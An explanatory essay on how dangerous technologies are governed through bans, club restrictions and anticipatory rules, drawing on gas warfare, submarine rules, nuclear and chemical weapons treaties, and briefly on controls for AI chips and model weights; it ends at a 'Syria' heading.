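# Matching governance to the technology: bans, restricted clubs and rules made in advance

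## Three ways to control a technology, and how to tell whether they work

A dangerous technology is governed by the laws, treaties and informal understandings that determine who may develop, own, sell and use it. For most of history, such rules dealt with conduct in war. In the twelfth century, the Catholic Church tried to stop Christians from using projectile weapons against one another, and the Hague conference of 1899 banned gas shells, bombs dropped from balloons and bullets that flatten in the body. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022), it was after the atomic bomb in 1945 that governments broadly accepted that they also had to limit the spread of some technologies in peacetime.

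Trager distinguishes three ways to control a technology. A *ban* forbids everyone it binds from using the technology, and often from making or holding it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. A *club restriction* leaves the technology with a few holders, who work to stop others from getting it. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned Americans to expect many more nuclear-armed states within a decade; today there are nine. *Anticipatory regulation* sets rules before the technology exists or is in use. In 1995, for example, states outlawed lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had taken them into regular service.

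The laser rule is also a ban. A single rule can fall under two of the headings because "anticipatory" describes when a rule is made, while "ban" and "club" describe whom it restrains.

### Where in a technology's life a rule can act

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, follow weapons from the laboratory to the battlefield and note the stages at which past agreements have intervened. Some agreements keep states from getting the underlying technology. Others permit the technology but forbid states to build or stockpile the weapon, or cap the number they may have. The least restrictive govern only how armies use the weapon in war. The three instruments compare roughly as follows across five such stages.

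| Stage | Ban | Club restriction | Anticipatory regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The widest bans forbid work on the weapon and leave the basic science open | Members carry on; they withhold know-how from outsiders | The usual point of entry: conditions on experiments and designs |
| Production | Often forbidden to all parties | Open to members, closed to outsiders | Conditions or a prohibition, in place before anyone has a factory |
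| Possession | Often forbidden; parties destroy old stocks | Members keep theirs, sometimes under agreed ceilings | Nobody has stocks to give up |
| Transfer | Often forbidden | The centre of the instrument: holders and suppliers refuse to sell | Can close a market before it opens |
| Use | Always forbidden; some bans stop here | Mostly left to deterrence and custom | Can rule out a use in advance, as with blinding lasers |

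A ban with gaps encourages people to exploit them. The Hague declaration on gas covered only projectiles, and early in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters. Club restrictions take effect mainly at the transfer stage, often through a *supplier group*, a set of exporters that agree not to sell listed goods to outsiders. Supplier groups can also support a ban. Members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement formed in 1985 without a treaty, control exports of the technologies a state would need for chemical or biological weapons, which nearly all states have renounced.

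Breaches are generally easier to see at later stages but harder to undo. An army that gasses its enemy cannot hide it for long, but by then it has the factories, stocks and crews. A laboratory has none of these, which is a good reason to act at that stage, although the laboratory may also be working on a vaccine.

### What makes a rule hard or easy to keep

That last problem, *dual use*, arises when a technology has both civilian and military applications, or both harmless and harmful ones. Trager describes companies that "print" DNA to order. They supply medical research, but they could also supply somebody who wants to rebuild smallpox, whose genome is public. In 2022 most of these companies voluntarily screened their customers and the sequences they ordered, but a customer with bad intentions could go to one that didn't screen.

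A government that cannot forbid the science can look for a *chokepoint*, an input that is scarce, hard to make and possible to monitor, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. Scharre and Lamberth recount that in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from chips made in Taiwanese factories. It could do this because it controlled the use of American equipment in those factories.

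*Verification* is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Sometimes it takes inspectors, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but often states can see enough from a distance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, had no verification clause, perhaps because its drafters assumed that states could see one another's shipyards well enough. The first American–Soviet agreements on strategic missiles relied on each side's own satellites. Limits on software are much harder to verify, because a bomb with advanced guidance software can look exactly like one without it, and a state could install banned code the day after inspectors leave.

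States care about verification because much restraint depends on reciprocity, with each side holding back because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could reply with gas.

Fear of retaliation can enforce a rule only up to a point. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, calculate this limit in a model of two countries that promise each other lower tariffs. Both gain from the deal, but each would gain more for a while by cheating, and the penalty for cheating is that the other side raises its tariffs again. With tariffs that start at 100 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a promised cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer retaliation,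 and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent even permanent retaliation fails. The exact figures are specific to the model, but the general pattern is that the more a rule requires its members to give up, the stronger the threat needed to enforce it. Downs and his co-authors expect the same pattern in arms reductions.

But rivals can respond to a violation only if they know what counts as one. A *focal point* is a line so simple that rivals can settle on it without detailed negotiation. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) develops the idea, again using the example of gas in the Second World War. A rule allowing some gas would have had to specify how much, where and under what circumstances. Each side could only guess which limit the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the obvious guess, even though another limit, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence, might have been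 fairer to both. Schelling concludes that a limit reached without full communication has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Korean War, the line between atomic weapons and all others held, but a line between small and large atomic bombs would have been much harder to maintain.

### Broken rules that work, and kept rules that do nothing

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) explains why it is a mistake to judge a rule by whether states obey it. Compliance is a match between behaviour and a rule, whatever produced the match. Effectiveness, in Raustiala's sense, is the desired change in behaviour that the rule causes. With dangerous technologies, the change that matters most is in the harm they do, so we should estimate the rule's *counterfactual effect*, which is the harm that would probably have occurred without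 the rule minus the harm that occurred with it.

Suppose a hundred states sign a treaty against a new nerve agent. Without the treaty, twenty of them would have built the weapon and used it in ten wars over thirty years, killing 5,000 people in each war, or 50,000 in total. With the treaty, four states build it in secret and use it in two wars, again killing 5,000 people in each. The four secret programmes and two wars count as six violations, and all six are front-page news. The treaty has still prevented 40,000 of the 50,000 deaths, or 80 per cent.

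The same hundred states now sign a second treaty, which bans a cannon that costs as much as a warship and hardly ever hits anything. All of them comply for thirty years, but the treaty prevents no deaths, because no general wants the cannon and no state would have built one anyway.

The first treaty's compliance rate also doesn't show whether the treaty worked. Ninety-six of its hundred members complied, but eighty of those would never have built the weapon anyway. The treaty could only have affected the other twenty members, and sixteen of them did not build it.

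Both patterns occur in practice. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though the Soviet Union falsified its figures, and Raustiala notes that the quotas changed almost nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, likewise requires many states to do only what they are already doing. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, adds the example of Russia under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The protocol measured cuts from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so by the time Russia ratified it, the country had already made huge cuts for reasons unrelated to the climate. Speed limits show the reverse pattern, because most drivers break them but traffic is still slower than it would be without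 them.

Many treaties are likely to be well kept but useless, because states choose what they sign. Some scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement matters little. They may be right, but the finding cannot show it without evidence of how much the treaties required. Downs and his co-authors compare these scholars to a school board member who hears no more wrong notes from an orchestra that has cut rehearsals than from one that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals now plays easier pieces. Downs and his co-authors would therefore measure a treaty's *depth*, the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it.

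Meyer worries about the opposite error, in which critics see a violation and conclude that the law has failed. The legal scholar Peter Spiro calls this the "Perfect Compliance Fallacy". A government may sign a treaty that it expects its successors to break, because the embarrassment of breaking it will push them towards partial compliance. At any given moment, such a state is breaking the treaty, but it may still be behaving better than it would have without one.

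All of this depends on what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can observe. In the nerve agent example, if only six states would have built the weapon without the treaty, and they would have used it in three wars, total deaths without the treaty would be 15,000. The same treaty, with the same six violations, would then have prevented 5,000 deaths, a third of the total instead of four-fifths. With the original figures, if armies in the eight wars fought without the nerve agent turned to artillery that killed 2,000 more people in each, the treaty would have saved 24,000 lives instead of 40,000.

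Sometimes a rule's effect can be estimated by comparing behaviour before and after it changed. When Montana dropped its daytime speed limit in the 1990s and told drivers only to be reasonable, the share of them going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months. Most of the fast drivers came from other states, so part of the rise may reflect who chose to drive there. Even a comparison this imperfect is rarely available for weapons treaties. Analysts instead estimate what would have happened without the treaty from conditions at the time of signing, or from the trend before it, and Downs and his co-authors concede that either estimate is crude. Trager's assessment of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a large scale, is typical of the evidence available. Trager infers that the impact of biological weapons is probably much smaller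 than it would have been without the convention, because only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to possess them and scientists could not admit to working on them. A footnote concedes that nobody can be very certain what states would have built and used without a convention, but adds that some leaders' willingness to shock and intimidate suggests the weapons would have been used more.

A control can also make the problem worse. Critics of the nuclear non-proliferation regime argue that its central bargain, civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons, led some states to start weapons programmes they otherwise would not have. The scholars Trager cites still disagree about this, and counting the states that kept the treaty could not settle the disagreement.

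Governments and campaigners are now trying all three instruments on artificial intelligence. Export controls keep advanced chips within a club, the European Union's AI Act partly concerns systems nobody has built yet, and some proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across most cognitive domains. Scharre and Lamberth liken AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any single weapon, and it is far from obvious which instrument fits a technology like that.

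## Which properties of a technology make control possible

In 1899 governments agreed not to use bullets that flatten in the body, and armies have mostly kept that agreement. In 1930 and 1936 governments agreed that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them, and the rule collapsed within weeks of the start of the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth explain such differences by how *desirable* and how *feasible* it is to control a weapon. They expect control to be most likely to succeed when it is both.

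The desirability of control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to the political or military order. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that have them find them too useful to give up. Fear of retaliation also makes control more attractive.

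Whether states can control a technology depends on four conditions. They must be clear about what the rule forbids, and they must be able to obey it, which is difficult when governments cannot fully control their own forces. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying not to bomb each other's cities, but in August 1940 German crews flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. States must also be able to see whether others are complying. Finally, control is easier when few states have to agree, and for much of the Cold War agreement between two was often enough.

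The model builds on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts, who studied arms control in general, and Rebecca Crootof, who studied bans. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, the lists match up roughly like this:

| Scharre and Lamberth | Watts's six criteria | Crootof's eight factors |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness; wide deployment | Proven usefulness; being the only means to some end |
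| Perceived horribleness | Wounds that military hospitals are not equipped to treat; disruptiveness; notoriety | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects; public opinion |
| Clarity | – | A narrow, clearly defined ban |
| Ability to comply | – | – |
| Verification | – | – |
| Number of states needed | – | How many states join, and which |
| Precedent and change over time | Novelty | An existing treaty |

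All of these sources agree that a uniquely useful weapon is the hardest to control. Watts adds that powerful states often try to suppress weapons that threaten the balance of power, but rarely succeed. Neither Watts nor Crootof separately lists whether soldiers could obey the rule or whether rivals could check that they had. The history of the submarine suggests that leaving out soldiers' ability to obey is a serious omission.

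### Bullets and submarines

An expanding bullet has a soft or hollow point, so it mushrooms inside the body and makes a wider wound. The delegates who banned it at The Hague were extending an 1868 ban on exploding bullets. The weapon they gave up was useful. Police forces and hunters prefer expanding bullets because they stop the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through it and hit a bystander. Scharre and Lamberth call the military ban strange for this reason.

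Part of the explanation may be that an army without expanding bullets still has ordinary ones, so it loses little. The rule is also easy to obey because it concerns a physical property of the bullet. A soldier fires whatever his government has issued, so he cannot break the rule by misjudging a situation in the field. No inspectors enforce it, but an army can look for violations by examining the wounds of its own soldiers. The only condition that makes control harder is the large number of states involved. The United States, however, never joined the declaration, and its forces have used expanding bullets in hostage rescues and counterterrorism.

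The rules for submarines came from those for surface ships. Under the law of the sea, a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only after providing for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its only real protection, and it has no room for the merchant ship's crew.

Germany nevertheless began the First World War by obeying these rules. Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913. It told Parliament the guns were purely defensive but told captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany answered the British blockade by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany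 accepted, but Britain refused, and pointed out that submarines could not effectively follow the rule anyway. Germany alternated between attacks and restraint until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

Governments then wrote the same requirement into the London agreements of 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to comply. British merchant ships again carried guns and now also had radios, so a ship stopped by a submarine could call in the navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped. In December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

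The submarine rule therefore did badly on nearly every condition in the model. Submarines were extremely useful against shipping, the line between merchant ships and combatants was blurred, and a captain who obeyed the rule put his boat at risk. Verification was probably the smallest problem, because everyone could see that ships were being sunk.

### Total bans and rules on use

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from cases like these that total bans usually outlast rules on use, which permit a weapon only against certain targets or under certain conditions. A rule on use leaves the weapon in the field, where junior officers decide in each case whether the conditions are met. Under a total ban, leaders can keep the weapon in central stores, and any use is plainly a decision to escalate. Complicated rules did survive in the American–Soviet missile treaties, but those treaties had only two parties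 and governed what each side built and deployed in peacetime.

Their appendix, which covers 44 attempts at control, allows a rough check. Three of the attempts, all from ancient India, have no known outcome. Of the other 41, Scharre and Lamberth rate 25 as successful or mostly successful. Four had mixed or partial success, six held only for a time, and six failed. Sorting their verdicts into these groups takes some judgement. For example, the 1868 ban on exploding bullets counts as a partial success here because states still follow it in spirit, although technology has overtaken it.

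| Kind of rule | Known outcomes | Successful or mostly so | Mixed or partial | Held only for a time | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | 13 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ban on development, production, stockpiling and use | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other ban, or unwritten norm, against making, holding or deploying | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit on numbers, ownership, deployment or testing | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
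| Limit on spread to other states | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule on how a weapon may be used | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Proposed ban that never took effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The figures fit the conclusion, but only three entries are rules on use: the submarine rules and two 1980 protocols, on landmines and incendiary weapons. The labels are also debatable. The appendix lists the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as a ban, although it allowed bombing elsewhere, and Scharre and Lamberth discuss bombing as a typical failure of rules on use. If we count that entry as a rule on use, such rules succeeded in none of four attempts and bans on use in eight of twelve.

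A more serious problem is that states don't choose between bans and rules on use at random. Other states rejected the complete bans on submarines that Russia proposed in 1899 and Britain proposed in 1921–22. France and others replied to Britain that the fault lay in how submarines had been used. Governments that want to keep a weapon tend to favour rules on use, but wanting it that badly would also make any rule harder to maintain. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked, and perhaps it would have, but the states that would have had to comply with it had already refused it.

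Comparisons that hold the weapon or the war constant are more informative. The 1980 rules on the use of landmines failed, while the complete ban of 1997 has mostly succeeded. This comparison is imperfect because the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. A better one comes from the Second World War, when Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use gas against each other. According to Scharre and Lamberth, bombing cities was largely ineffective, so its military value is a weak explanation for the failure of restraint. The simplicity of "no gas" more plausibly explains why restraint held for gas but not for bombing.

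### What inspectors learn besides the truth

Rivals rarely agree to inspections, even though verification matters so much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. They point out that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory.

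They set this out in a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal without inspectors is possible only if the expected cost of cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward for good behaviour. G is what the arming state gains by getting the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. In the model, success is immediately visible, so the arming state loses its reward whether the programme succeeds or is detected.

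In an invented example, the states are disputing something worth 100. Without a deal they fight, which gives the watching state 70 and the arming state 20 and destroys the other 10, so S is 10. With the new weapon the arming state would get 70, so G is 50. The programme costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of success. The temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, and the deal holds only if τ is at least one-third.

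If spies and satellites would catch the programme only one time in five, the states need inspectors. Suppose inspectors raise the chance to three in five, but learn so much about the arming state's defences that attacking it is now worth 85 to the watching state instead of 70. The watching state will attack unless a deal gives it at least 85. The arming state can get 20 by keeping inspectors out, so it won't accept less. Together they require 105, but there is only 100 to share, so no deal is possible. If inspectors had learned less, so that an attack was worth only 72, the two states would require 92 and a deal would still be possible.

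Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The trade-off would also explain why the battleship limits of 1922 and most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that states could monitor without inspectors.

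Some technologies suffer from this problem much more than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, based on the technology's appearance, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly a civilian version could become a military one. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. States need closer inspection when military uses are hard to distinguish, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

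Long-range missiles are distinguishable and have few uses, so they present the fewest obstacles to control. Nuclear technology is harder to distinguish, but its uses are narrow enough that states can tolerate intrusive inspections. Warships and military aircraft belong to large industries with many secrets, but other states can recognise them from a distance. Drones, cyber weapons and many space systems are hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". They classified 24 technologies, meant to cover everything states have armed themselves with in the modern era, and found that states reached agreements on almost none of those in the dead zone.

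The Hague ban on expanding bullets forbids only their use in war, so it doesn't require anyone to inspect gun shops. This avoids the problem of the dead zone, where expanding bullets would otherwise seem to belong too because civilians buy them openly.

### Hindsight and missing cases

The people who scored these weapons already knew whether attempts to control them had succeeded. In 1899 many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, so an analyst scoring their military value that year would have rated it low and might well have predicted that states could control them. Military value and horribleness also have no common unit, so an analyst can adjust their relative weights afterwards to fit almost any outcome. A fairer test would use scores from people who knew the weapon but not its history, but neither model includes such a test.

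Whether a control succeeded is also open to interpretation. Scharre and Lamberth count American and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons as a success, though one now under threat. Vaynman and Volpe cite the superpowers' attempts to limit the same weapons as a failure. Both judgments are defensible, because the two governments signed no treaty but did hold back from deploying the weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count any restraint as success, without estimating what states would have done otherwise. Some of their 25 successes, such as the ban on weapons on the moon, required governments to give up very little. They acknowledge that bans of this kind have worked only where deployment had low military value.

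The evidence for reciprocity is better. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had stopped, but Morrow concluded that one-sided restraint is rare.

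Politics may also matter more than any property of the weapon. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) criticises American academics for writing as if hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations alive. According to New Books Network's (2026) summary of Vaynman's latest book, *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. Neither view contradicts the technological models outright, because Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, other things being equal.

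The choice of cases is harder to correct for. Most weapons never attract a serious attempt at control, so a list of attempts probably overstates the chance of controlling a weapon picked at random. But lists of treaties omit weapons that states quietly decided not to build. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that we forget the dangerous weapons that never appeared. His examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a design by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States also gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

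Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, and says that many need further investigation. Their causes are often unclear. For example, he attributes the decline of the early electric car to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as likely a cause. A project that engineers dropped because it would not work is not evidence of restraint. Maas accepts that some cases are like this, but argues that a few others were dropped because of public pressure, treaty commitments or concern about risk.

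The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter criterion. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a "resisted temptation" is a case where concern about harm to others, or another ethical concern, outweighed a strong incentive to go ahead. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three candidates that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated:

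- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the research.
- Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power. In the United States, safety oversight has multiplied construction costs by ten.
- Researchers rarely run human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose to test a treatment. The first such trial of a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by other means.

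Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, particularly when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have unusual influence early on. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on use can also slow development, because engineers learn by building. But he doubts how much temptation anyone resisted. Geoengineering would benefit the whole world, and no single company could have collected those benefits. This suggests that control also depends on how much of a technology's value its developer can keep, a property the arms control models largely miss. Korzekwa expects AI developers to keep more of their technology's value than the builders of nuclear plants could.

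### Physical assets and things that can be copied

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and partly because they differ from one another, so they are illustrations and not a representative sample. He considers whether each technology posed serious risks, was dual-use, had high entry costs, and depended on physical assets that governments could control.

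Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption was risky and dual-use, but it was cheap to develop and consisted mostly of algorithms and software. The early internet posed little danger, and it was expensive to enter at first but became cheaper. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as risky but cheap to enter, with physical assets that governments could control, such as cell cultures. He rates it as not dual-use only because he judges it as it stood in the 1970s and treats biological weapons separately.

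His clearest lesson is that physical assets are much easier to govern than knowledge or software. A government that loses a secret cannot get it back, and other countries can reach the same result through their own research. Nuclear controls include secrecy but concentrate on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. American export controls on encryption probably slowed its spread, but the people who most wanted strong encryption got it anyway.

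A trained AI model consists of code and *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. Training a frontier model, however, requires a great deal of specialised hardware. Vermeer thinks that nuclear-style monitoring might suit AI if the technology remains expensive, depends on hardware that governments can track, and poses a danger that they agree on. If people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, controls on hardware may fail, and aggressive controls could damage the economy for little gain in security.

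Even if governments could track hardware, they would still have trouble distinguishing its uses. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Inspectors might have to look inside to find out, and the owners would then have to worry about what else the inspectors saw.

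## How a ban can work although it is broken: chemical and biological weapons

The owners of chemical plants have had that worry since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A plant that makes pesticide can look much like one that makes nerve agent, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors inside. The convention's 193 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023. In the same years, Syria gassed its own citizens, assassins used a nerve agent in an English city, and Ukraine counted more than 14,000 Russian attacks with tear gas and other chemicals.

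Whether the ban has prevented much harm all the same depends on why states that could use gas mostly don't.

### When cheating pays

Coe and Vaynman's comparison of what a cheat expects to gain and to lose applies to bans as well. In its simplest form, a state has reason to keep a ban as long as

g < p × c

Here g is the state's gain from cheating, p is the chance that others detect it, and c is the state's loss if it is exposed. Suppose an army values a gas attack at 20 on an invented scale. If the enemy is 90 per cent likely to know who did it, and its reply would inflict a loss of 50, the expected loss is 45, which is more than the gain. If the victims have no gas of their own and a powerful ally shields the attacker, the loss from exposure might be only 15. The expected loss is then 13.5, and the attack is worthwhile. Secrecy also makes cheating more attractive, because it lowers p.

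One violation therefore need not destroy the ban. Syria's use of sarin did not change what Brazil would gain or lose by using gas. Other states have reason to recalculate only if the response persuades them that p or c is smaller than they had assumed, so a weak response can damage the ban more than the violation itself. Britain similarly warned in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, that repeated violations will embolden others if they go unchallenged.

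Five features of a ban affect these terms, and the chemical and biological bans have them to very different degrees.

| Feature | Effect on the calculation | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple line | Raises p, because any use counts as a violation | No toxic chemical as a weapon, whatever its source | No germ or toxin as a weapon, but defensive research may continue |
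| Destroyed stockpiles | Lowers g, because a cheat has to rebuild first | Inspectors watched the destruction of all declared stocks | States destroyed their own stocks with no international inspectors present |
| Detection | Raises p | Inspectors, designated laboratories, investigations | No inspectors |
| A response to cheating | Raises c | Loss of membership rights, sanctions, sometimes force | A complaint to the UN Security Council |
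| Stigma | Raises c, and may stop leaders from weighing g at all | An ancient aversion to poison | The same aversion, extended to disease |

### Gas in two world wars

In 1914 nobody knew how effective gas would be as a weapon. France tried it first, with tear gas grenades that its police had already used to catch a gang of bank robbers, but the grenades had no effect in the open air. Two German attempts then failed as well, according to Scharre and Lamberth. In October 1914 Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, who noticed no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, but the gas liquefied in the cold.

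On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French lines. The 1899 declaration on gas shells did not cover this method. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops and opened a gap in the front. Germany didn't exploit the gap, partly because its men were reluctant to walk into the gas. Britain retaliated with chlorine a few months later at Loos, and the wind blew much of it back into the British trenches.

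In the inequality, g looked large in 1915 because both sides were desperate to break the stalemate and gas might have done it. The loss from retaliation looked small to Germany because it suspected that France was about to use gas whatever Germany did. American newspapers had wrongly reported a French gas shell.

By the end of the First World War, the armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas had killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's 17 million dead. Armies fired more than 700 gas shells for each person gas killed. Gas terrified troops, but it was not decisive because most soldiers with masks survived.

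In 1922 the five main victors agreed to ban gas, but France never ratified the treaty and it did not take effect. The *Geneva Protocol* of 1925 repeated the ban and added bacteriological weapons. It forbade only use, so its members could go on making and storing gas. Many of them, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, so in practice they had promised not to use gas first.

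Countries without gas got little protection from this arrangement. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none.

Countries that could retaliate with gas almost entirely refrained from using it against each other. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War, and none of them used it in any meaningful way against the others. Britain's plans for resisting a German invasion help explain why. British planners expected explosives to work better than gas against troops landing on the beaches. They reserved gas for ports that the Germans had already captured, where dockworkers would have no masks. This limited use did not justify risking gas attacks on London.

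Scharre and Lamberth conclude that the protocol helped by giving both sides a limit to observe, but that the decisive change since 1914 was that every general staff now knew gas would add suffering without winning the war. That seems right about the great powers, and it suggests that the protocol itself made rather little difference, since the same governments with the same stockpiles might well have deterred each other without it. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* instead attributes the momentum for the later treaties to extensive use of these weapons in both world wars. For the Second World War, that is accurate only if it refers to Japan's attacks on China and to the Nazi gas chambers, because armies used almost no gas on the battlefields of Europe.

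### Iraq, and the decision to destroy the stocks

Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used them on a much larger scale in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol decades earlier. For its government, g was large because Iran attacked in waves of poorly protected infantry, and c was small because the foreign governments that backed Iraq did little more than express concern. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people by the usual estimates.

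Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides in that war used gas, but Iran disputes this. In November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told the other members of the convention that Iran could have replied in kind but chose never to make or use chemical weapons, according to Javan Online's *ایران با وجود توان پاسخ متقابل، هرگز سلاح شیمیایی نساخت*. A government's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but if this one is true, Iran is a rare case of a state that kept to the ban while under gas attack, even though it had the means to break it.

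The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which governments signed in 1993 after about 25 years of effort, closed most of the protocol's gaps. Members may not make or keep chemical weapons, or use them even in retaliation. Any toxic chemical intended as a weapon counts as one, even if it is not on the convention's lists, so a chemist cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. Inspectors use the lists to know which industrial chemicals to watch.

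Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, most of it Russian and American, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for model UN students. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records that its destruction was completed in July 2023. The figure covers only what members declared, and it also leaves out shells that armies abandoned abroad. Japan still has to clear those it left in China during the Second World War. It has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027, according to the Chinese delegation, as reported in the state-run Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

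In the Second World War, the threat of retaliation with gas enforced the rule. Members that keep the convention have destroyed their stocks and can no longer retaliate in kind, so the penalty for cheating has to be something else, such as sanctions, conventional strikes or disgrace. But destroying the stocks also makes g smaller for everyone. An army without shells, storage sites or trained crews cannot use gas in a crisis without first spending months or years rebuilding them while inspectors and foreign intelligence services watch. This trade-off works well against states that might be tempted in an emergency, and less well against a government that never gave up its weapons.

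### Syria

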